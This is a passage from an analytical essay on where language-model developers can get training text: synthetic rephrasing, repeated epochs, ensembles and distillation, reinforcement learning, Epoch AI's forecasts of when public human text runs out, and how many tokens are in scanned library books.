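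The results are rough. The word problem is just a question about who Williams was, with no calculation, and the list of frequently asked questions contains no questions. DeGeneres was almost certainly not a client, since she was born in 1958 and Williams, whose career began in the early 1920s, died in 1980. She probably owned one of his houses later. The same mistake appears in the tutorial, so a model trained on both versions would be exposed to it twice.

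The next step is to filter the outputs. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues discarded outputs that were unfinished or shorter than 50 tokens, and deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". Rules like these catch broken text but not false statements, so they would miss the error about DeGeneres. The prompts tell the model to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers, but this works only if the model follows them.

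The last step is to mix the rewritten text with human originals. Niklaus and colleagues used equal amounts of each in most of their experiments, which worked better than synthetic text alone. For the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA added the generated questions to the end of the human passage they came from, so a model trains on the author's wording first and then practices retrieving the facts.

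A book is harder to rewrite than a web page. Su and colleagues noticed that their rewriter left out more detail from longer texts, so they split documents into segments. For generating questions and answers, each segment and its instruction could total at most 1,000 tokens. At that limit, a 900-page book of 530,000 tokens would become more than 500 segments. The model would rewrite each one without access to the rest, so it would miss an argument that runs across several chapters. Moonshot's method carries some context from one segment to the next, which should improve continuity, but the model still rewrites each segment without access to the whole book.

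### Reasoning that people leave out

People seldom write out all their reasoning, so rephrased versions of their text contain little of it. A chemistry textbook gives the product of a reaction but rarely explains each step a chemist would take to predict it. Tramel describes how NVIDIA generates the missing reasoning. In one example, a model receives a passage about the Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a ring, and writes a question about what two particular chemicals would produce. A model then works out the answer step by step without access to the passage. NVIDIA made nine million such samples in eight fields of science and mathematics. Including them as 4% to 8% of the training mix raised scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

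Another experiment in Tramel's lecture suggests that this kind of text has lasting effects. Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them from reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and science. After pretraining, it scored 49.94% on code, compared with 40.89% for a model trained without the examples. Both models then went through later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Later training did not make up for the missing examples, as the model pretrained with them scored 32.43% on LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming, and the other scored 13.16%.

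Synthetic text is especially well suited to code because a developer can test code by running it. If a model translates a Python program into C++, they can compile the translation and compare its output with the original's. Microsoft used a related check for phi-4. A model wrote problems to fit existing code, and the researchers kept only the pairs that matched. Running a program can't verify a claim about who commissioned a house in Los Angeles.

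### What synthetic text costs

Tramel estimates that rewriting text with a 12-billion-parameter model, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC, costs between $46 and $87 per billion tokens. FinePhrase took about 14,700 hours of NVIDIA chip time, or $76 to $91 per billion tokens at the rental prices he assumes. At these prices, a 100,000-word book's worth of synthetic text costs roughly a cent. At $20, buying and scanning a used book costs about 2,000 times as much. But the synthetic text is a new version of text the developer already has, while the used book may contain facts that no model has learned.

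Generating synthetic text also takes little computing compared with training. A model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token, a third of what it uses to train on a token. Generating Nemotron-CC's 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens therefore took about 15% as much computing as training an 8-billion-parameter model once on the whole collection.

Tramel expects each new generation of chips to make synthetic text about ten times cheaper. At his estimated prices for 2028, a developer could rewrite 5 trillion tokens a hundred times for $40,000 to $200,000. He warns against such a plan because models stop improving when the extra text keeps the same format. Varying the format well takes experiments. Datology AI, a data-curation company that made a rephrased collection called BeyondWeb, says good synthetic text is difficult to produce and there is "no silver bullet". The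 company has a reason to stress the difficulty because it sells help with it, but most of the older prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tried did no better than the best human-written web collection.

### What the teacher already knew

The model that writes synthetic text, called the teacher, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A student model trained on the synthetic text may be learning what the teacher already learned from that writing. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's synthetic textbooks, so what phi-1 learned from them depended on the human text GPT-3.5 was trained on. If this explains most of the gains from synthetic text, then it is mainly a way to transfer what a larger model has learned from people.

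Supporters of rephrasing reply that the facts come from the document in the prompt. Su and colleagues say that their method does not use the model as a "knowledge bank", so a fairly small one is enough. Experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, who trained a student with 6.2 billion parameters on a mix of web pages and rewritten text, support this view. When a teacher with only 1 billion parameters did the rewriting, the student's average score was 16.85, compared with about 13.4 for the same model trained on web pages alone. With a teacher of 27 billion parameters, the student did no better, scoring 16.69. If students were learning mainly from the teacher's knowledge, the much larger teacher should have helped.

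More accurate teachers did not produce better students either. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematical problems, 78.9% of Qwen 3's equations were correct, compared with 57.3% of SmolLM2's, yet the models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 7,619 began with the word "Problem". Microsoft used GPT-4o as phi-4's teacher, yet phi-4 beat it in science and mathematics.

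These results make it unlikely that rephrasing works mainly by passing on facts, but students could still inherit skills that the teacher learned elsewhere. Karpathy told Patel that small models are "almost certainly distilled", meaning trained on the output of larger ones. A teacher with 1 billion parameters may therefore have got much of its skill from a far bigger model. It had also trained on much more text than the 21 billion tokens its students received, and it learned from that text what a tutorial looks like and which facts on a page are worth keeping.

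The reply doesn't work for NVIDIA's chemistry questions, because the model has to answer them without the passage, using what it learned in training. For rephrasing, researchers can separate the two explanations by having a model write training text without help from a stronger one.

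## The case for learning more from the text already held

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a wider study of how much a model can learn from a fixed body of text. The teacher was the same size as the student and had trained on the same 200 million tokens, yet the student became the better model. Kim and colleagues expect learning more from fixed text to matter more each year, because the amount of computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%.

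Their work supports a third position, that ordinary training leaves much of a text unlearned, and a developer with spare computing power can use it to learn more from the text it already has. On this view, neither unread books nor synthetic text is what developers need most.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest method is repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much extra passes are worth. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced D, the number of training tokens, with an effective number, D':

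D' = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a constant, about 15.4, fitted to the training runs. D' is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect. For four epochs, R is 3, so e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and D' is U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 3.73 times the distinct text.

| Epochs | Effective text, as a multiple of the distinct text | Value of the last pass, relative to new text |
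|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |

However many passes a developer makes, the effective amount never exceeds 16.4 times the distinct text.

For the developer with 14 trillion tokens, four passes over the data would have about the same effect as one pass over 52 trillion distinct tokens. The corrected scaling law predicts that this would lower the loss by about 0.012 compared with a single pass over the original data, roughly a hundred times the improvement from adding a million new books. But the developer would have to pay for four times as much training, while the books might cost only $20 million.

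The formula also fails to predict that loss will eventually get worse, because D' can only rise. In real runs, loss does get worse because the model overfits, meaning that it memorizes the wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the problem but left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

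Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into a term of its own. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the penalty for repeating them, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with every extra pass and with N/U, the number of parameters per distinct token, because a large model with little text has more room to memorize it. In the most detailed version, which fits the data best, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

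Lovelace and colleagues tested that version against the two older formulas. They used each one to choose a model size and a number of epochs for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing, then trained a model with those settings.

| Formula used to choose the settings | Parameters | Epochs | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
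| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

All three runs used about the same amount of computing, but the bigger model, trained for fewer epochs, learned more from the same text than the other two. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the reverse, a smaller model trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team took from Hoffmann's experiments. When Lovelace's team refitted those constants to the Muennighoff runs, the two analyses agreed.

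The models in this test had between 1.4 and 4.4 parameters per distinct token. A 700-billion-parameter model with 14 trillion distinct tokens has only 0.05, so the simple formula gives a much smaller penalty per pass. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their fit holds for the largest models. The formula's shape isn't settled for small models either. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes an extended formula that made better predictions for pass counts left out of the fitting.

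A developer might also repeat only its best text, such as a collection of books, within a much larger body of web pages. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens. The damage was greatest when a medium-sized set of documents appeared many times. A tiny set repeated very often or a larger set repeated a few times did less harm. In the worst case, the largest model's loss was no better than a run without repetition would have reached with two-thirds of the computing. Repeating the books might still help if they were much better than the web pages, but the developer would have to test different numbers of repeats.

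### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues combined repetition with three other methods. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of filtered web text, or fewer than 400 books of 900 pages, but set no limit on computing. They first tried the usual approach of making more passes over the text and using bigger models. Both eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

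Kim and colleagues first tried stronger regularization, meaning techniques that discourage memorizing. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Recurring patterns in the text push the parameters back up, while the quirks of a single page fade. For their larger models, a weight decay of 3.2 worked best, about thirty times the 0.1 that developers usually use. With this setting, bigger models were better again, and the loss fell along a smooth curve toward 3.43.

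Lovelace and colleagues found further support for strong weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%. But the higher setting made models worse when they trained on each text only once, so it helps only developers who are short of text.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of documents, then averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. One theory they cite is that a single model tends to rely on only some of the useful clues to what comes next in a text, and that separately trained models pick up different ones. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged together, beat the loss of 3.43 they projected for a single model of unlimited size.

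To express these gains as a saving of text, they calculated how much text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Saving in the best model trained | Projected saving with unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times less text | 2.29 times less |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times less text | 5.17 times less |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is a projection for infinitely many models of infinite size. The figure of 3.75 comes from five actual models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The paper's rule of thumb for ensembles implies 16 passes over the text for each model, or 80 in all.

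Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every model in it has to process every token. The third method, distillation, reduces the compute needed by training a single model to imitate the group. Kim and colleagues trained eight models of 300 million parameters, which together had a loss of 3.32. They had this ensemble generate text without any prompt, then trained one new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the generated text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size without distillation, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

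They also distilled a single teacher of 300 million parameters, in the experiment described at the start of this section, and the student matched the projected 3.43. The teacher had trained only on the 200 million tokens, so synthetic text can help a model even when it adds no outside information. This teacher wrote freely, but Roberts and colleagues also saw gains when a model of the same size, trained on the same text, rewrote human documents.

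Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving in data for mathematics. They continued training Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.58% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.23% for a single model that continued training on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. But part of the gain came from better settings and repeated passes, which raised a single model's score by about 5 points. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, so the comparison doesn't show that the other 69 billion tokens were nearly useless.

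The savings in pretraining from scratch held up as Kim and colleagues increased the text from 200 million tokens to 1.6 billion, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings would continue. But 1.6 billion tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the filtered public web, and a leading developer can't easily spare the compute for 80 passes over trillions of tokens.

Other researchers are trying different ways to learn more from limited text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses long synthetic documents. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. The training program hides different tokens on each pass, so diffusion models can keep learning from repeated text for longer.

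A method can save a great deal of text while using more computing, so Patel and Han's finding that newer text saved more computing than newer model designs doesn't necessarily count against this third position. Their warning about filtering is more relevant. A developer who keeps only the best pages has to repeat them dozens of times, and they cite evidence that this works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

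### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's recent figures show how fast pretraining can improve in practice. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

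Most of this improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

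The cause is unclear because OpenAI has not disclosed what its models trained on. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of date, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the acceleration has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it may have applied two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power all at once.

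The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible because OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. OpenAI made that change with GPT-4o in 2024, so it is unlikely to explain a break in 2026.

A shortage of text clearly did not hold OpenAI back on code, but the figures don't establish whether the company needed less text or had found more of it. Better training methods, larger models, synthetic code or newly scanned books could each have produced the same curve. A company could also run short of good human prose while its models still got steadily better at predicting its own software.

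### Learning from tasks instead of documents

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls, and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he objected to basing a limit on AI development on it, partly because it doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

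Some of the figures in Kaplan's argument appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. They compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores 12 points below o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

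Reinforcement learning starts from a task instead of a document. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of dates. The model makes sixteen attempts, and a checking program runs each one on a set of test lists. If three attempts pass, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Nobody needs to have written a solution, and the model may find a method that appears nowhere in its training text. The model learns from which attempts worked, so the developer needs a supply of suitable tasks and a way to check the answers.

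This type of training also has limits. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas a document in pretraining provides a correct answer for every token. The model also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce, so it still depends on what it learned in pretraining. And the gains may not spread far beyond the tasks developers choose. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time that reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure comes from a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

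Even so, the table weakens the case for using books to improve general ability. OpenAI's models improved substantially between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in how well they predicted text. A developer might reasonably choose a better set of programming tasks over a million books.

### What better methods cannot supply

Someone who wants to buy books can accept most of this and still argue that a method which gets more from every document will also get more from a new book. If the saving projected by Kim and colleagues held for the largest models, a million new books would be as useful for training as about five million under the usual approach.

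That overstates the benefit, because the developer's existing text becomes more useful by the same factor. On Kim and colleagues' curves, the part of the loss that more text can remove shrinks as the amount of text grows, with an exponent of about 0.235. A recipe that needs 5.17 times less text has already removed about a third of that part, so the same million books would lower the loss by about a third less than under the old recipe. For text of average quality, better methods therefore make new books somewhat less valuable.

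The reply is stronger for particular facts, such as the date of the flood recorded only in one parish history. A model cannot learn that date from extra passes over other books, and neither can an ensemble trained on them. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for guessing the date correctly, but only if the checking program already had it, and someone would have had to copy it from the parish history.

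Strong weight decay might even make rare facts harder to learn, because it favors patterns that recur, and a date that appears once in 200 million tokens gets little reinforcement. Kim and colleagues did not test this. They measured loss on ordinary web text and scores in everyday physical reasoning, school science and mathematics. A model could improve on all of these measures without retaining rare facts, such as the dates of floods in a parish.

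## How much human text is left

The less unused human writing developers have left, the more urgently they need new books, synthetic text or better methods. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the usable stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also gives an 80% chance that developers would be using the full stock by a date between 2026 and 2032. As 2026 is almost over, we can compare the forecast with what has happened so far.

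### From the size of the web to 300 trillion tokens

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from its search results. They picked 100 words and measured how common each one was in a large sample of web pages. If a word appeared on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reported 250 million results for it, the index would have about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but estimates varied so much from word to word that the 95% interval ran from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

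An average page in the Common Crawl archive has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. At those averages, an estimated 250 billion web pages would hold about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues also ran a simulation using the full range of each estimate instead of its middle value, and got a median of 510 trillion.

Much of that text is too poor to train on. One team they cite filtered out about 30% of a web collection. Another got its best results from about 10% of the original text and gained nothing by adding the rest. From such findings, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making models noticeably worse. They then adjusted for repeated passes over the same text, which Muennighoff's experiments suggested could make it worth 3 to 15 times its size. They lowered the top of that range to 5 because few developers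 make so many passes.

| Step | Tokens left, in trillions |
|---|---|
| All text in Google's index | 510 |
| After filtering, if 20% is good enough | about 100 |
| After counting each token three to five times | about 300 to 500 |

The 300 trillion figure counts the same text several times, and only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct. Tramel's figure of 15 trillion for the filtered public web is much lower, mostly because he was describing what developers can readily download. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, and keeping 10% to 40% of that would leave 13 to 52 trillion.

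The count of web pages is the weakest step in the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. They took the number of results from a Google service for programmers, but Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many for the same words. The estimate could also be too low. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one group that studies languages online puts the true share at 20%. If that group is right, there could be 2.25 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Their interval is wide enough to cover either error.

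### When developers would use it all

To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The largest sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028.

They made a second projection from computing power. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so the number of training operations, C = 6 × N × D, comes to 6D²/20. That rearranges to:

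D = √(20C/6)

They expected the largest training run of 2028 to use about 5 × 10^28 operations, for which the formula gives 408 trillion tokens. They gave the two projections equal weight, and the median year in which human text would be fully used was 2028.

Developers would use up the stock of human text sooner if they trained small models on extra text. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and measure it as a multiple of 20 tokens per parameter. If developers overtrained by a factor of 5, they would use the whole stock by 2027, and at a factor of 100 they would have used it by 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of 10.

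Models could keep improving for a while after developers had used all the human text. Epoch AI estimated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, building bigger models could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before they flattened out.

Epoch AI has already revised this forecast once. In 2022 it predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that this text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections, such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text several times without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five. The first forecast failed partly because it assumed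 a special role for books and papers that the experiments did not support.

### The forecast in late 2026

Several developers have disclosed the size of their training sets since Epoch AI published the forecast. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion in *Kimi K2* (2025). That model's successor, Kimi K2.5, trained on about 15 trillion more, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The figure for DeepSeek V4 comes from Kili Technology, which sells data services. The Chinese lab MiniMax announced the largest figure when it released M3 in June 2026.

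| Model | Year | Training tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 15 of text and images, after Kimi K2's 15.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | on the order of 100, including images |

The largest disclosed training sets of 2025 were well above the 24 trillion tokens that the growth trend implied. For 2026 the trend implied 58 trillion, and only MiniMax has given a higher figure. That figure is hard to compare with the others because it covers documents in which text and images alternate, and because the company wrote that its new system could supply that much data, not that M3 trained on all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be using far more or far less text than any of these companies.

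These numbers also overstate how much human text developers are using, because a training set can include synthetic text and several passes over the same pages. No disclosed set comes close to 300 trillion tokens of human text. As far as is publicly known, the scenario in which developers used everything by 2025 did not happen, even though some of them overtrained far more than Epoch AI considered. Alibaba says it trained all its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, so it was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the efficient ratio. But overtraining a small model takes little compute, and it requires no more text than training the larger models in the same family.

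Epoch AI still published the 2024 estimate unchanged in May 2026, but has become less worried about the consequences. In September 2025, its *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest of that time. It judged that finding enough data "may be challenging" but that synthetic data and other media should make up the difference. By the square-root formula, that much computing would require about 32 times as much text. Starting from 36 trillion tokens, that is more than 1,000 trillion, at the very top of the range for the whole human stock. Epoch AI's optimism therefore depends on synthetic text and images working as training data, and in 2024 it considered synthetic text reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

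### How many tokens are in books

Harvard has published the best evidence for estimating how much text books contain. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library's collection, which Google had scanned. They contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume.

Google says it has more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. If they average 246,000 tokens each, as Harvard's volumes do, they contain about 9.8 trillion tokens in total, though that estimate may be too high.

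One uncertainty is the average length of a book. Harvard's collection includes bound material other than books, and 60% of it dates from 1820 to 1920, so it may not be typical. The count also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. For the full set of Harvard scans, including some still in copyright, the count ranged from 248 billion tokens with GPT-4o's method to 312 billion with Mixtral's. An English book of 100,000 words has only about 133,000 tokens, and 40 million such books would total 5.3 trillion tokens.

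Scans also contain a lot of clutter. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) cleaned the Harvard collection, which reduced it by about 10%, to 217 billion tokens. They removed nearly two million duplicate page scans, along with page numbers and the headings at the top of each page. They also removed two versions of a library notice about a fine of five cents a day, which together had appeared about 40,000 times.

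Duplicate books are harder to allow for. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 3.84% of Harvard's volumes were near-copies of others, but a single library has little reason to buy the same book twice. Google scanned the collections of many libraries, so duplicates probably make up a larger share of its scans. HathiTrust, a shared digital library that gets about 95% of its books from Google's scanning, had more than 15.7 million volumes in 2017. EdSurge's *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017) reports that these came to about 8 million unique items after allowing for duplicate copies and multi-volume journals. Halving Google's total would probably underestimate the amount of distinct text, because each volume of a journal contains different text.

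| Assumption | Tokens in Google's 40 million books, in trillions |
|---|---|
| Harvard's average length | 9.8 |
| Harvard's average length after cleaning | 8.8 |
| 100,000 words a book | 5.3 |
| Harvard's average length after cleaning, with half the books duplicates | 4.4 |

Google's books therefore probably contain 5 to 10 trillion tokens. Even 10 trillion is about two-thirds of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 and a quarter of what Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout. It is about 3% of Epoch AI's 300 trillion, but that comparison understates the share from books, because Epoch AI counted each web page several times and a developer can also train on books more than once. It would add about 10% to the 100 trillion distinct tokens on the usable web.

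Cohen and Hansen put the number of books ever published at well over 100 million. At 133,000 to 246,000 tokens each, 100 million books would contain roughly 13 to 25 trillion tokens, including 8 to 15 trillion in the 60 million books that Google has not scanned. If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year, adding Google's books to the text on the web would give about six more weeks before training uses all of it, and adding every book ever published would give about three more months.

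Scanning errors reduce the value of this text more than its quantity. Google's ratings of its own text recognition averaged 88 out of 100 for Harvard's volumes, and some volumes were rated far lower. To help developers find the bad passages, Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small model to measure how predictable each paragraph was, in bits per byte, for nearly all of the collection's 1.4 billion paragraphs. The most predictable, at 0.03 bits per byte, was a column from a 1906 patent report that repeats "General Electric Company". The least predictable were mostly garbled scans, but mathematical notation and text in languages rare in the model's training data also had high scores. A developer who removes the highest-scoring paragraphs to get rid of scanning errors would also lose some of the most obscure text.

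### Meta's estimate of 5%

Meta estimated its share of the world's books in an internal document, complaining that it had "only collected 5% of the world book content" from Anna's Archive, a website that gives access to pirated books. The *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes the document as part of a lawsuit against Meta by the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors.

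The lawyers quoted only those words and did not explain how Meta arrived at the number. A simple count of titles would give roughly the same figure. Quartz puts the number of pirated books at 7.5 million. If that is 5% of the total, there are 150 million books in the world, which fits with Cohen and Hansen's "well over 100 million". But the lawyers also wrote that Meta downloaded tens of millions of pirated books and other works, so its share of the world's books may have been higher by the end.

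At the lengths used above, 7.5 million books contain 1.0 to 1.8 trillion tokens. Even if Meta used all of them, they would make up at most 5% of Llama 4 Scout's training tokens. The other 95% of the world's books would contain perhaps 20 to 35 trillion tokens, about as much as a single large training set.

The case also gives some idea of how hard it is to get books legally. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the court's findings, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it expected.

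### What could shrink the supply

Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. They can also block crawlers or put their text behind a login. Some do this for practical reasons. According to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, AI developers have been scraping library websites so often that the libraries have had trouble serving their usual visitors.

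Epoch AI's equation for the size of the web has no term for pages that crawlers can't reach, but blocking would have to be very widespread to change the forecast much. If it cut the usable web in half, training sets growing 2.4 times a year would reach the limit only nine or ten months earlier. Blocking crawlers today also doesn't remove a site's older pages from existing snapshots of the web, such as those going back to 2013 that NVIDIA used to build Nemotron-CC. It mainly reduces the supply of recent text, and the loss is worse if the publishers with the best editors are the most likely to block.

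AI-written text makes human writing harder to find without removing any of it. Villalobos and colleagues left AI-written text out of their estimate, but they noted that OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, so OpenAI's models were producing 9% to 25% as much text as people uploaded. Most of OpenAI's output presumably stayed in private conversations, so the share of new web pages written by AI may have been much lower.

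AI-written text doesn't affect the older part of the web, which is most of it. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of human text to grow by between 0% and 10% a year. Suppose it would have grown by 10% a year, but people stopped writing for the web altogether in 2024. By 2028 the stock would be about a third smaller than expected, and developers would reach the limit about five months early. More likely, developers will have to put more effort into separating human pages from AI-written ones, and will lose some good human pages by mistake.

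### What could enlarge it

Private text is the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each have on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Facebook posts and comments alone come to about 100 trillion, ten times as much as Google's books. Using all this text would delay the limit by about a year and a half. But it would seriously violate people's privacy, and the text is scattered among rival companies and probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

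Paying people to write isn't practical on this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers can also get more text from documents they already have or can easily collect, such as reports, theses and articles posted as PDFs. Columns, tables and footnotes can make it difficult to extract the text in the right order. MiniMax attributes much of its increase in training data to a new system for handling documents that mix text and pictures.

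Libraries are adding smaller amounts. The Boston Public Library and the Harvard group released text from 1.47 million newspaper pages printed between 1795 and 1930. If a page averages 10,000 tokens, they contain about 15 billion tokens. The library has tens of millions more pages on microfilm. At the same rate, 30 million pages would contain 300 billion tokens, more than all the books Harvard released. Old newspapers are especially hard to convert to text because of their dense columns, decorative typefaces and damaged paper.

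Harvard's experience suggests that other libraries could release their Google scans fairly quickly. Cargnelutti and colleagues needed at least 15 days to download Harvard's collection because Google first had to convert most of the files. They could not retrieve about 71,000 volumes, some of which Google may never have scanned. But the collection's 242 billion tokens are "just a drop" compared with what advanced systems use, according to a news story excerpted by infoDOCKET (2025). Kimi K2's training set is more than 60 times as large.

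### Scarce in which sense

Human text is not scarce yet, if "scarce" means that little of it exists. The web has about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, more than twice as many as the largest text collections that developers have disclosed. Human text could become scarce around 2028 if training sets keep growing as fast as Epoch AI expected. There are too few books to change that date much.

The answer is different for languages with little text online. Harvard's collection has at least a million tokens in each of 230 languages, and Cargnelutti and colleagues point out that a few million tokens can make an important difference to a model in such a language. A shelf of books that would be a negligible part of an English training set could be a large part of all the text available in one of these languages.

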